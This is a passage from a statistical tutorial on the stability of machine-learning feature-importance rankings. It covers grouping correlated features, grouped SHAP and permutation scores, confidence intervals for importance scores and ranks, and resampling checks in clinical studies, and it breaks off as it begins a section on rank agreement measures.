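### How much depends on the cut-off

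The tutorial sets its cut-off by eye. A cut-off of 1 leaves at most one feature alone in a cluster, because two single features are never more than 1 apart. If the feature set contains only A and B, the procedure would put them in one cluster and delete one of them, even though they are independent. If we add a copy of A, the distance between B and the cluster containing A and its copy rises to about 1.15 (Ward's distances grow with cluster size), and B gets its own cluster. The groups can therefore change with the feature set.

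A threshold on the correlation is easier to interpret. In *Prioritizing candidate eQTL causal genes in Arabidopsis using RANDOM FORESTS*, Hartanto, Sami and colleagues (2022) clustered features with a correlation of at least 0.6. But a threshold doesn't guarantee that all members of a group are similar if groups can form through chains of correlated pairs. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, and so do Y and Z, the correlation between X and Z can be as low as 0.28.

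The correlation threshold used for grouping can decide which feature ranks first. With one copy of A in the data, a threshold of 0.95 keeps A and the copy separate, and B ranks first. A threshold of 0.85 groups them, and the pair ranks first. An analyst should show the ranking at two or three thresholds and say so if the order changes.

Parr and colleagues trained a forest to predict each feature in the same breast cancer data from the other 29. The score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.995 for the mean radius and 0.434 for the least predictable feature. An analyst can adapt this to check the group boundaries by predicting each feature from those outside its group. If the prediction is good, the group is probably missing a member.

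### Scoring a group

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, review scores that work with any type of model. Three of them extend the methods for single features:

- Shuffle all the group's columns together, moving each patient's values as a block.
- Remove all the columns and retrain the model.
- Treat the group as one player in the Shapley calculation.

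Moving each row's values for a group as a block keeps combinations within the group realistic. For example, if sex and pregnancy are in one group, shuffling them together produces no pregnant men, but it can still produce a pregnant 80-year-old if age is outside the group.

For a model in which the group's contribution is simply added to the rest, *Grouped variable importance with random forests* proves that

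$$I(\text{group}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{the group's contribution to the prediction})$$

We can apply this to A and its copies:

1. With one copy, each member has a coefficient of 0.368, so the group contributes 0.368 × (A + copy). The variance of that is 0.368² × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 0.516, and the score is 1.03.
2. With two copies, each coefficient is 0.25. The variance is 0.25² × (3 + 6 × 0.9) = 0.525, and the score is 1.05.
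3. If we drop the whole group and refit, only B remains, and it explains 0.25 of the variance. The loss of R² is therefore 0.766 − 0.25 = 0.516 with one copy and 0.775 − 0.25 = 0.525 with two.
4. B is independent of the group, so the group adds the same R² whether it enters the model before B or after it. Its Shapley share as one player equals the loss in step 3.

| Score for A and its copies as a group | {A, B} | {A, one copy, B} | {A, two copies, B} | B |
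|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled together | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Dropped together, loss of R² | 0.49 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| One player, Shapley share of R² | 0.49 | 0.516 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute value of summed SHAP | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Sum of members' mean absolute SHAP | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shuffled together, divided by group size | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

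The group ranks above B in every row except the last, whereas A's own permutation importance falls from 0.98 to 0.125. The small rise in the group's score is correct, since the extra copies improve the predictions slightly. Even with unlimited copies, the shuffled score would reach only 1.09.

Real forests behave similarly. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* simulated groups of up to 16 features with correlations of 0.9, using 1,000 observations and 500 repetitions. As a group grew, its joint score rose and the sum of its members' separate scores fell. *Random survival forests with multivariate longitudinal endogenous covariates* (2022) applies joint shuffling to the type of forest that Wang and colleagues used.

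These results depend on the group being complete. If the data contain two copies of A but the analyst groups A with only one of them, shuffling that pair gives an importance of 0.475, just below B's 0.50. Dropping the pair lowers R² by only 0.035, because the copy left outside the group replaces it.

Au and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with three groups of ten features. The first two groups were almost identical and mattered more to the outcome than the third, which was nearly unrelated to them. Shuffling gave the groups scores of 2.64, 2.57 and 1.75. Dropping each group and retraining gave scores of −0.01, 0.00 and 1.01, so the least important group ranked first. Au and colleagues recommend shuffling when the groups are nearly unrelated, because it takes less computation, and retraining when they overlap. Retraining avoids creating impossible patients, but it gives two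 interchangeable groups scores near zero, as it did here.

They address this with a stepwise procedure that starts with the best single group and repeatedly adds the most helpful remaining one. In 100 random subsamples, it started with the first group 46 times and the second 54 times, then always added the third. It also added the other of the first two groups, a near-copy of the one it started with, only 15 times. Readers can see from these counts that the first two groups are interchangeable, which a single column of scores would not show.

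### Adding up SHAP values

To score a group of variables with SHAP, the analyst should add the members' SHAP values for each patient, take the absolute value of that sum, and then average over patients. Many analysts instead add up the members' bars in a SHAP chart, which usually gives the wrong total because the bars show mean absolute values and so ignore direction. If creatinine raises a patient's predicted risk by 3 points and urea lowers it by 2, the pair raises the prediction by 1 point, but adding the absolute values gives 5.

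*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) defines group importance this way for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, plus some interactions. The group's score can never exceed the sum of its members' scores, and the two are equal only if the members never push the same prediction in opposite directions.

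The table shows little difference for A and its copies, because they nearly always push the prediction in the same direction. The difference is large for the earlier pair C and D, which have a correlation of −0.5 and coefficients of 0.8. Each has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.64, so adding the two gives 1.28. But the mean absolute value of their summed contribution is also 0.64, so adding the bars doubles the group's importance.

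Adding up bars also favours large groups of useless features. Suppose a model has used ten independent features to fit a little noise, and each has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05. The bars add up to 0.50, more than B's 0.40. If the contributions are roughly normal, summing them for each patient before taking the mean absolute value gives about 0.16.

The better calculation can still mislead, because it measures how far the group moves the prediction, not how much accuracy the model would lose without it. Bosschieter and colleagues simulated two highly correlated features and set the outcome to 1 whenever the first exceeded the second. The group scored lower than either feature did individually, because the two contributions nearly cancelled for most samples. Yet the two features completely determined the outcome, so a model without them could do no better than chance.

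Summing the SHAP values of a group's variables for each patient can also give a different result from treating the group as one player. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree if the groups are independent and the model adds their contributions without interactions between them. In their simulations with an additive linear model, the gap widened as the correlation between groups increased. Shares of R² show the same effect in the earlier example of an incomplete group, where A and one copy form a group and the other copy stands alone. Adding the members' shares gives the group 0.35, but treating it as one player gives 0.275.

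Treating groups as players also greatly reduces the computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the Shapley formula falls by a factor of more than ten trillion.

### Where groups mislead

Keeping one feature from each cluster, as the scikit-learn tutorial does, gives a short and fairly stable list. But the tutorial keeps whichever feature comes first in the file, so reordering the columns could put a different name at the top of the chart. If the chart shows only the kept feature, a reader can't tell that a deleted one would have done equally well. Listing the deleted features beside the one kept fixes this.

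A more serious error is possible when the correlation is negative. The tutorial's distance ignores the correlation's sign, so C and D would look like partial substitutes. Together they explain 64 percent of the variance, but either one alone explains only 16 percent. Clustering doesn't use the outcome, so it can't tell interchangeable features from features that predict much better together. Before deleting any features, the analyst should check that a model with only the representatives predicts about as well as the full model.

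The importance scores of independent features add up, so a group can rank high because it has many members. Suppose a model contains B and seven unrelated features that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. Shuffled separately, each of the seven scores 0.08. Shuffled together as a "lifestyle" group, they score 0.56 and outrank B, which scores 0.50. The group score is correct for the seven features jointly, but someone could move the group up or down the ranking by changing which features count as lifestyle.

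Adding features unrelated to the outcome doesn't change a group's importance score when the whole group is shuffled together. In another simulation in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, only one feature in the group was related to the outcome, and the score stayed the same as the group grew from 2 to 16 independent features.

The same paper proposes dividing a group's score by its size, so that an analyst choosing between two equally useful groups picks the smaller one. That makes sense for shortening a list, but in a ranking it brings back the original problem. In the last row of the table, the A group barely beats B with one copy and loses with two. Au and colleagues give another example, in which a group of six features has two useful ones and a group of two has one, and all the useful features have equal effects. The larger group is about twice as important, but dividing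 by size puts the smaller group first. Reporting the undivided score with the number of members beside it avoids both problems.

Group size matters when interpreting a result from Bosschieter and colleagues. Among 105,336 hip replacement patients in Pennsylvania, they found that a group of community variables was the most important predictor of death within 90 days, with about eight times the importance of race. The group contains at least eight variables, including household income, internet access and walkability, and they compared it with single features. Only 0.3 percent of the patients died, roughly 300 people, and the researchers computed importance on the training data, so some of the group's lead could be noise that the model fitted.

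**Correlation within the group.** Au and colleagues simulated three groups of features, with the same formula linking each group to the outcome. The groups had equal importance scores when the correlations within them were equal. When the features of the third group were made much less correlated than those of the first, the third group's importance in a random forest averaged less than half the first group's. They regard this as a distortion, and the forest did tend to use features from the highly correlated group for its first splits, including features with no effect. But part of such a gap can reflect a real difference in importance. Two features with coefficients of 1 have a joint permutation importance of 4 if they are independent and 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9.

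A group's score doesn't show which of its members matter. Hartanto and colleagues ranked genes of the plant *Arabidopsis* by how likely they were to control the activity of other genes. They computed drop-and-refit importance for single features and then for clusters. A feature called "network weight" joined the most important ones in the cluster analysis because it was correlated with the number of protein interactions. But that number already ranked near the top on its own, so the result doesn't show that network weight adds anything. To check whether a given member does, a reader could compare the group's score with and without it.

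Many clinical features correlate moderately with several groups, and no cut-off places them clearly in one. The methods of Parr and colleagues and Bosschieter and colleagues allow a feature to appear in more than one group. This is better than an arbitrary assignment, but the chart should mark the shared features, because the scores of overlapping groups count the same information twice.

### Evidence that grouping steadies rankings

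One argument for grouping comes from *The Attribution Impossibility*, which proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to a single model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. If two features are interchangeable, either order is equally likely after retraining. The paper recommends averaging SHAP scores over many models and reporting such features as tied, which keeps the order of the groups stable. Grouping similarly gives up only the order within each group.

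*TangledFeatures* (Sunny, 2025) tests a method that keeps one representative from each cluster of correlated variables. The task was to predict two backbone angles of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that structural biologists often use as a test case, from the distances between its atoms. The method links every pair of distances whose correlation exceeds a threshold set by the user, and treats each connected set as a cluster. It then trains many random forests, each with one randomly chosen member per cluster, and keeps the member of each cluster with the highest average importance. Finally, it discards representatives that contribute very little.

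Sunny compared this method with four other selection methods, including the lasso, and with no selection. It paired each with four types of predictive model and ran the whole process on ten bootstrap resamples. It measured stability by the overlap between lists of top features, corrected for chance, and by the rank correlation between SHAP rankings. For the first angle, the new method stayed close to the maximum on both measures, while two of the other methods fluctuated strongly.

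This is better evidence than a comparison of final models would be, because each resample repeated the choice of representatives. However, it comes from one small molecule, and the method ranks representatives without scoring the groups. Sunny describes the loss of accuracy as slight, which is true of most of the models, but for the second angle the R² of gradient boosting fell from 0.80 without selection to 0.60 with it.

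Group rankings still depend on the scoring method. Bosschieter and colleagues studied depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents over 1,396 visits, sorting 154 features into nine groups. Life events and trauma ranked first, although only five of that group's features were among the top 20 individually. Five of the nine groups scored higher than the strongest single feature, emotional stability. Two other methods agreed on the top two groups. But tests of memory and reasoning ranked third under their new method, fifth when each group's features were shuffled together, and seventh in an earlier study that also used shuffling. Bosschieter and colleagues prefer third place because many studies link depressive symptoms to such tests. Those studies support including the tests, but they don't show how the group should rank against sleep or social support.

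## Confidence intervals for scores and for ranks

Grouping near-copies removes the most arbitrary part of a ranking, but the gaps between the remaining scores may still be noise. A confidence interval shows how large that noise could be. It is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 percent. For importance scores, the analyst has to decide whether "repeated" means rerunning the explanation software, scoring the same model on other patients, or recruiting other patients and training a new model.

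### What an interval covers

**Random sampling inside the method.** Sampled SHAP values and permutation scores vary even for the same model and patients. An interval for this noise shows how much they would vary between reruns. The analyst can make it as narrow as they like by using more computing time.

Most scores are averages over test patients, so a different sample of patients would give different scores even with the same model. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) compared this noise with the noise from shuffling in permutation importance. More shuffles hardly changed the spread of the scores, while more test observations reduced it.

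A different sample of training patients would also produce a different model. A confidence interval reflects this variation only if the analyst retrains the model on many such samples, repeating any variable selection and tuning each time.

The running example shows how much the last source can matter. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to 200 patients, using A, one equally good copy and B. The standard formulas give a standard error of 0.079 for A's coefficient and 0.034 for B's. A's is larger because only 19 percent of A's variance is independent of the copy. Over repeated training samples, A's mean absolute SHAP would usually fall between 0.17 and 0.42, and B's between 0.35 and 0.45. B ranks first in the best possible model, but A or its copy would rank first in about one in eight training samples.

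Suppose the analyst trains one model and computes SHAP values on a very large test set. A's interval shrinks to almost a single number. That number is correct for this model, but it could be 0.20 or 0.40, while the best possible model gives 0.29.

The false positives that Chamma and colleagues traced to ordinary permutation in linear models have the same cause. As the test set grows, the interval for a useless but correlated feature narrows around a nonzero value, and the analyst becomes more certain of an effect that does not exist.

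### Three clinical papers and what they resampled

Many clinical papers now report a stability check on their feature rankings, and its value depends on details in the methods section. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026) studied 206 children in Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. SHAP ranked C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, first in their best model, a support vector machine. To check the ranking, they drew 100 bootstrap samples from the 165 training children and computed the model's SHAP values on each. The top five features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 samples. The team concluded that the rankings were not artifacts of "specific data splits or sampling variability".

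They do not describe retraining the model between samples. If they did not retrain it, the check shows only that one model's average SHAP values stay similar over slightly different sets of children. It does not show whether a model trained on another 165 children would use the same features. This is a concern here because the third and fourth features are the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two kinds of white blood cell) and the percentage of neutrophils, and the percentage of lymphocytes is also in the top ten. These three measurements overlap heavily, so a retrained model could easily shift weight from one to another. About 34 of the training children would have needed oxygen, which is not many to settle the question.

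In *Development and internal validation of a post-retrieval machine learning models for OHSS*, Meng, Xia and colleagues (2026) did retrain for their stability check, but they mistakenly used the test patients instead of the training patients. The study had 500 patients, 40 of whom developed ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome (OHSS), a complication of fertility treatment. The team trained on 350 patients, selected four of 25 variables with the lasso and single-variable tests, and added synthetic cases to balance the training data. For the stability check, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the 150 test patients and refitted a random forest to each.

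These refitted forests learned from fewer than half as many patients as the published model, including only about 15 women with the syndrome, so they provide little evidence about that model. Their ranking also differs from its SHAP ranking. The ratio of two hormones, LH and FSH, ranked second in the refitted forests, with a "High" stability grade, but it is not among the three features that the paper names as most important by SHAP. Progesterone on the trigger day is one of those three, but it ranked last in the refitted forests, with a "Low" grade.

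The grades also depend on an easy criterion. Meng and colleagues counted how often each feature ranked in the top three, but only four features were left to rank, so a feature ranked at random would meet the criterion 75 percent of the time. The four reported frequencies, 91, 82, 70 and 57 percent, necessarily average 75 percent. The "High" grade begins at 80 percent, only five points above chance. The column labelled "Rank CI" contains the mean rank plus or minus one standard deviation, which is not a confidence interval. For the number of eggs retrieved, it runs from 0.85 to 2.83, extending below 1, the best possible rank. Because the team did not repeat the selection of four variables from 25, the table leaves out what may be the largest source of instability.

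A better example is *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?*, in which Takaoka, Ruban and colleagues (2026) reanalysed their own survey of students at one university in India and one in Japan. Their preliminary analysis had suggested that different lifestyle factors mattered in the two countries. This time, they refitted a random forest to 200 bootstrap samples of the training students to get intervals for the importance scores. To test the difference between countries directly, they drew 70 of the 482 Indian students at random, matching the size of the Japanese group, refitted the forest for predicting stress, and repeated this 300 times. The Japanese scores fell inside the 95 percent range of the scores from these draws for every feature except one food category with almost no importance.

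The apparent difference between countries was therefore no larger than the difference between small and large samples from one country. Takaoka and colleagues rightly add that a real difference could still exist, since 70 students are too few to detect one. The test takes little effort and is worth running when comparing rankings between two hospitals of different sizes.

### Bootstrap with refitting

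To cover the whole procedure, an analyst can do the following:

1. Draw as many patients as the study has, at random and with replacement.
2. Repeat every step that used the data, including imputation of missing values, variable selection, tuning and training.
3. Compute the importance scores on the patients who were not drawn, about 37 percent of the total.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and keep the scores of every feature from every round.
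5. For each feature, report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its scores.

If a round drops a variable during selection, its score for that round is zero.

Random forests complicate bootstrapping because each tree already trains on its own bootstrap sample. The usual software computes permutation importance on the out-of-bag patients, those the tree did not draw. If the analyst has already drawn patients with replacement, some appear more than once in the data. One copy can then end up in a tree's training sample while another is out of bag, so the tree is tested on a patient it was trained on.

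About 47 percent of a tree's out-of-bag rows are copies of patients on whom the tree trained, because each row's patient has on average one other copy in the resampled data, and each copy has a 63 percent chance of entering the tree's training sample. Only 16 percent of the original patients are left as valid test cases for any one tree, compared with 37 percent in an ordinary forest. The tree's errors on the copied patients are too small, which distorts the importance scores. Scoring on patients outside the outer sample, as in step 3, avoids the problem, and so does treating all copies of a patient as one person when deciding who is out of bag.

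Drawing with replacement can bias feature selection even without the outer bootstrap. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* reports simulations in which no feature was related to the outcome, so the forests should have selected all features equally often. Forests that drew patients with replacement selected features with many categories more often. This bias disappeared only when the researchers combined a different type of forest with sampling without replacement.

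### Subsampling

Subsampling avoids duplicates by drawing smaller groups of patients without replacement. The analyst refits the forest on each group and records the scores. These vary more than they would in the full study because each group is smaller, so the analyst multiplies the scores' standard deviation by the square root of the group's share of the patients. If a study has 400 patients, and a feature's scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 across groups of 100, the standard error for the full study is 0.06 × √(100/400) = 0.03.

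The correction assumes that noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which is usually reasonable for averages. The groups should be small compared with the study, because large groups share most of their patients, which makes their scores agree too closely. But a forest trained on a group that is too small may behave differently from one trained on everyone.

*Variable selection in social-environmental data* uses a resampling-based standard error for random-forest importance, which Ishwaran and Lu proposed in 2019, to decide which variables to keep. With p variables, each gets a 100 × (1 − α/p) percent confidence interval and is kept if the interval excludes zero. For 20 variables and an α of 0.05, that means 99.75 percent intervals, which are about 1.5 times as wide as 95 percent intervals. Without the adjustment, about one of 20 useless variables would, on average, seem to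 matter.

Refitting a model does not guarantee correct importance scores. *But Are You Sure* gives an example with three features, the first two highly correlated, and an outcome equal to the first feature plus noise. The researchers drew 100 subsamples from one data set and fitted a linear model to each. The mean absolute SHAP value of the first feature was consistently too low. In the original data set, part of the first feature's effect probably appeared by chance to belong to the second, and the same error recurred in every subsample. The spread of refitted scores therefore needs the square-root correction or a similar one before anyone reads it as a confidence interval for the true importance.

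### Intervals for drop-and-refit importance

Drop-and-refit importance has the most complete theory. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a feature or group s as

$$\psi_s = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,s})$$

where V measures predictive performance, such as R², accuracy or the area under the curve. f₀ is the best possible prediction from all the features, and f₀,ₛ the best possible without s. The score belongs to the population and not to any one algorithm.

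An analyst has only estimated models in place of the best ones, and one might expect their errors to spoil the interval. They matter less than expected because the best model sits at the top of a hill. Near the top the ground is almost flat, so a small error in the model causes a much smaller loss of performance. If the models improve fast enough as the sample grows, only ordinary sampling noise remains. The procedure is:

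1. Divide the patients into, say, five parts.
2. Leave out one part, and train a full model and a model without s on the other four.
3. Measure both models' performance on the part left out, and take the difference.
4. Repeat for each part and average the five differences.
5. Compute the standard error from how much the patients' individual contributions vary, and report the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

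Steps 1 to 4 are called cross-fitting. Suppose the full model classifies 400 of 500 patients correctly and the reduced model 380, so the importance is 20/500 = 0.04. Each patient contributes 1 if only the full model was right, −1 if only the reduced model was right, and 0 otherwise. If there are 45 patients in the first group and 25 in the second, the standard deviation of the contributions is 0.37. The standard error of the importance is then 0.37/√500 = 0.017, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.007 to 0.073.

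Williamson and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 4,000 observations. With cross-fitting, the intervals' coverage approached 95 percent as the samples grew, for every type of model they used. Without cross-fitting, coverage did not approach 95 percent for random forests or for a blend of several algorithms. Coverage was also too low in small samples with many useless features.

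The interval is unreliable when a feature's true importance is zero, which is often the case an analyst most wants to detect. The best models with and without the feature then make the same predictions for every patient, so in large samples the differences between them and the standard error both shrink to zero. The interval is based on the ratio of the two, and that ratio depends on which shrinks faster. A test that uses the interval may therefore reject zero importance far too often or almost never.

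The remedy is sample splitting, in which the analyst estimates the full model's performance on one half of the patients and the reduced model's on the other half. Each half has its own sampling noise, so the difference has an ordinary standard error even when the true importance is zero. In the example above, the full model's accuracy would be 0.80 on 250 patients and the reduced model's 0.76 on the other 250. The standard error becomes √(0.80 × 0.20/250 + 0.76 × 0.24/250) = 0.037, more than twice what it was, and the estimate of 0.04 is no longer distinguishable from zero. Splitting gives a valid test but needs far more patients.

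Sample splitting and cross-fitting are both necessary. In the simulations, the sample-split test had the correct false-alarm rate only when the models were also cross-fitted. An analyst can use the same theory to test whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.01, instead of zero. This is often more useful to a clinical team, because in a large enough study even a trivial contribution is statistically significant.

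Shapley shares of performance have the same difficulty when a feature has zero importance. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) distinguishes noise due to sampling patients from noise due to sampling coalitions. For such a feature, the patient noise is zero in large samples, and the coalition noise vanishes as the number of sampled coalitions grows. The paper also uses sample splitting to handle this.

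Williamson and colleagues applied their test to 611 HIV viruses to find which parts of the virus's outer protein predict whether the antibody VRC01 can neutralise it. They scored each group of features by how much it improved prediction over the patient's geographic region alone, a small reference set of the kind described earlier. The p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the sites where the virus attaches to human cells and 8 × 10⁻⁹ for the sites that the antibody touches. Both groups clearly matter, but the tests compare each group's importance with zero, not with the other group's, so they give no reason to rank one above the other.

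### Many small fits instead of many large ones

Drop-and-refit importance requires a new model for each feature, and resampling multiplies the number of models. Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, avoid most of this computation by training many small models, each on a "minipatch" of randomly chosen patients and features.

One set of small models, each trained on some of the patients and some of the features, gives both a feature's score and its confidence interval. For a given patient, the full prediction is the average over all models that did not train on that patient. The prediction without feature j is the average over those that also did not use j. The difference in error between the two predictions is the patient's contribution to the score, and all the patients' contributions together give the interval. With 50 features and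 5,000 models, each trained on ten features and a fifth of the patients, about 4,000 models did not train on a given patient, and about 3,200 of these also did not use feature j. The analyst does not have to train more models or set aside any patients.

According to *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026), the method is especially good at detecting important features when features are correlated, because averaging many small models steadies the predictions. However, *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) explains that the interval describes the trained ensemble, and describes the population only under further assumptions, essentially that the ensemble predicts about as well as the best possible model. Because none of the small models uses all the features, this needs to be checked by comparing the ensemble's accuracy with an ordinary model's.

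### From scores to ranks

Readers mostly use the order of the features, but confidence intervals for separate scores do not translate directly into intervals for ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini show the problem with a boosting model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from seven features. They trained the model once, and it explained 94 percent of the variance in new data. They then drew 1,000 separate samples of 50 observations and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP in each, so the rankings could differ only because of test-set noise. One order appeared in 69.4 percent of the samples, and another, which put the month ahead of whether it was a working day, appeared in 29.1 percent.

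A simple way to get a confidence interval for a feature's rank is to bootstrap the observations, rank the features in each sample, and report the middle 90 percent of that feature's ranks. In simulations, these intervals did not always cover the true ranks. One reason is that bootstrap samples carry over chance differences in the original data. If ten features are equally important, one still gets the highest score by luck. Because every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same data, that feature keeps ranking near the top and its interval stays there, although any rank from 1 to 10 would be equally correct.

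Their own method compares the features in pairs:

1. For each observation, record the absolute SHAP value of every feature.
2. For each pair of features, run a paired t-test in both directions on the differences between their values. Seven features give 42 tests.
3. Correct for the number of tests with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 42, the next by 41 and so on.
4. For each feature, count how many others are significantly more important and how many are significantly less important.
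5. The best possible rank is 1 plus the first count. The worst is the number of features minus the second count.

With one sample of 50 observations, they obtained these results at the 90 percent level.

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
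| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

The intervals are simultaneous, so all seven contain the true ranks at once with a probability of at least 90 percent. A reader can therefore pick out any feature after seeing the table without invalidating its interval. With the same confidence, the true top three are among the features whose intervals include third place or better, which here are hour, year, temperature and working day.

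### A worked example with five features

In this invented example, a model predicts a patient's risk of kidney decline, and an analyst estimates each feature's mean absolute SHAP by subsampling and refitting the model. The scores, in percentage points of risk, are 6.0 for creatinine, 4.1 for albumin, 3.7 for NT-proBNP, 2.2 for age and 0.9 for sodium.

For each of the ten pairs of features, the analyst takes the difference between the two scores in every subsample and computes the standard error of that difference. For 95 percent confidence in all ten intervals at once, each interval needs a level of 99.5 percent, so it extends 2.81 standard errors either side of the difference instead of 1.96. This is the Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and slightly stricter than Holm's method. For albumin and NT-proBNP, the difference is 0.4 and its standard error is 0.5, so the interval is 0.4 ±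 1.4. Each cell of the table gives the interval for the row feature's score minus the column feature's score.

| | Albumin | NT-proBNP | Age | Sodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.2 to 3.6 | 0.6 to 4.0 | 2.1 to 5.5 | 3.4 to 6.8 |
| Albumin | | −1.0 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 3.3 | 1.8 to 4.6 |
| NT-proBNP | | | 0.2 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 4.2 |
| Age | | | | 0.2 to 2.4 |

Only the interval for albumin and NT-proBNP contains zero. Counting the clear differences gives the rank intervals.

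| Feature | Score | Clearly more important | Clearly less important | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 6.0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Albumin | 4.1 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| NT-proBNP | 3.7 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Age | 2.2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sodium | 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

A bar chart would put albumin second and NT-proBNP third. If the true difference were 0.4 points, a repeat of the study would reverse them about one time in five. Separating them would take a standard error of about 0.14, which would require roughly twelve times as many patients. The data also do not show that the two are equally important, because the interval includes a true difference of 1.5 points.

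Comparing the features' separate intervals would have been misleading. If the standard errors of the individual scores are 0.5 for NT-proBNP and 0.4 for age, their 95 percent intervals are 2.7 to 4.7 and 1.4 to 3.0. These overlap, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. The two scores come from the same models and patients and tend to rise and fall together, so their difference varies less than either score alone.

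### Where rank intervals fail

The paired t-test assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed, which fails when a few patients have very large SHAP values. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated 30 correlated features whose products and squares determined the outcome, and explained a random forest. With Holm's correction, every interval was correct in only 8 percent of experiments with 100 observations, and in 1 percent with 500 or more. A bootstrap-based correction did better with 100 observations, at 63 percent, but fell to 14 percent with 3,000. They recommend a robust test for such data. A histogram of the SHAP values is enough to reveal the problem.

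In better-behaved data, by contrast, the intervals were wider than necessary, with coverage close to 100 percent when the target was 90. Useless features widen them further. In a data set with 118 features, 31 had a score of exactly zero, and each of these got an interval covering all of the last 31 places. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out such features first.

Their method can also cover retraining if each row of the table holds the scores of one retrained model instead of one patient. They did this with a data set of criminal records, training 10 and then 40 models on 3,000 records each, and the intervals from 10 models showed clear uncertainty. But the t-test treats the training sets as independent, and these overlapped heavily because the whole data set has only 6,172 records. Training more models also narrows the intervals without adding any new people to the data. With thousands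 of models, the intervals would give a very precise estimate of the average ranking for this data set but very little information about the ranking in a new one.

### Verifying only the top of the list

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, argue that correcting for every pair of features is wasteful when readers care only about the first few. Their test starts with the highest-scoring feature and checks whether it is really more important than every other feature, accounting for its having been chosen for its high score. If it passes, the test moves to the second feature, and it stops at the first failure. All the ranks verified before that are correct with a probability of at least, say, 95 percent. A variant checks whether the top five features are the right five, in any order.

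When the runner-up is the closest rival, as is usual, the test reduces to comparing two scores. Suppose two features have SHAP values of 0.30 and 0.25 for one patient, each estimated from 100 sampled coalitions with a standard error of 0.02. The difference is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.028, a ratio of 1.77, which is below the threshold of 1.96. Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for how many samples should be enough, in this case about 123 per feature. Their software then draws fresh samples for both features and tests again. It must discard the old samples, because repeatedly adding data and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false verifications.

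They explained the predictions of neural networks on five data sets with SHAP and with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs at random points nearby. On a German credit data set with 20 features, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants at the 5 percent level. Their method tended to verify more ranks than Neuhof and Benjamini's, and its error rate stayed within the limit in all 60 settings.

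These experiments fix both the model and the person whose prediction is explained, so a verified ranking is one that the software would reproduce if run again. This is useful because a loan applicant should not get a different main reason each time the software runs. For a medical ranking, this reproducibility is only a minimum requirement, because verified ranks can still change with another test set or training sample.

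### The feature set stays fixed

Every interval in this section assumes a fixed list of features. Resampling rows, whether by bootstrap, subsampling or splitting, cannot show how adding a variable missing from the data would change the scores.

Takaoka and colleagues' study unintentionally shows that a narrow confidence interval for a feature's importance does not indicate what will happen when that feature is removed. They first predicted obesity with body mass index among the features, although obesity is defined by body mass index. Its importance was 0.91 out of a total of 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.84 to 0.92. When the team removed body mass index, the combined importance of the other features rose from 0.09 to 1, and the model predicted no better than chance.

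Training on more patients narrows the confidence intervals but does not keep the ranking from changing when an input variable is added. If a regression uses only A and B, 200 training patients give A a mean absolute SHAP of 0.56, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.62. B's interval runs from 0.34 to 0.46, so A clearly ranks first. With 20,000 patients, A's interval narrows to between 0.55 and 0.56, but adding one equally good copy of A to the inputs would still put B first.

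## Testing a ranking by retraining and by changing the inputs

To find out how much a ranking depends on the list of variables, an analyst has to change the list, retrain the model and compare the two rankings. The comparison needs a measure of agreement, and the common measures can give very different results for the same two rankings.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose someone retrains a kidney model three times on the same six features and gets these invented ranks.

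| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Albumin | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| NT-proBNP | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Age | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sodium | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Potassium | 6 | 6 | 5 |

**Spearman correlation** uses the positions of all n features:

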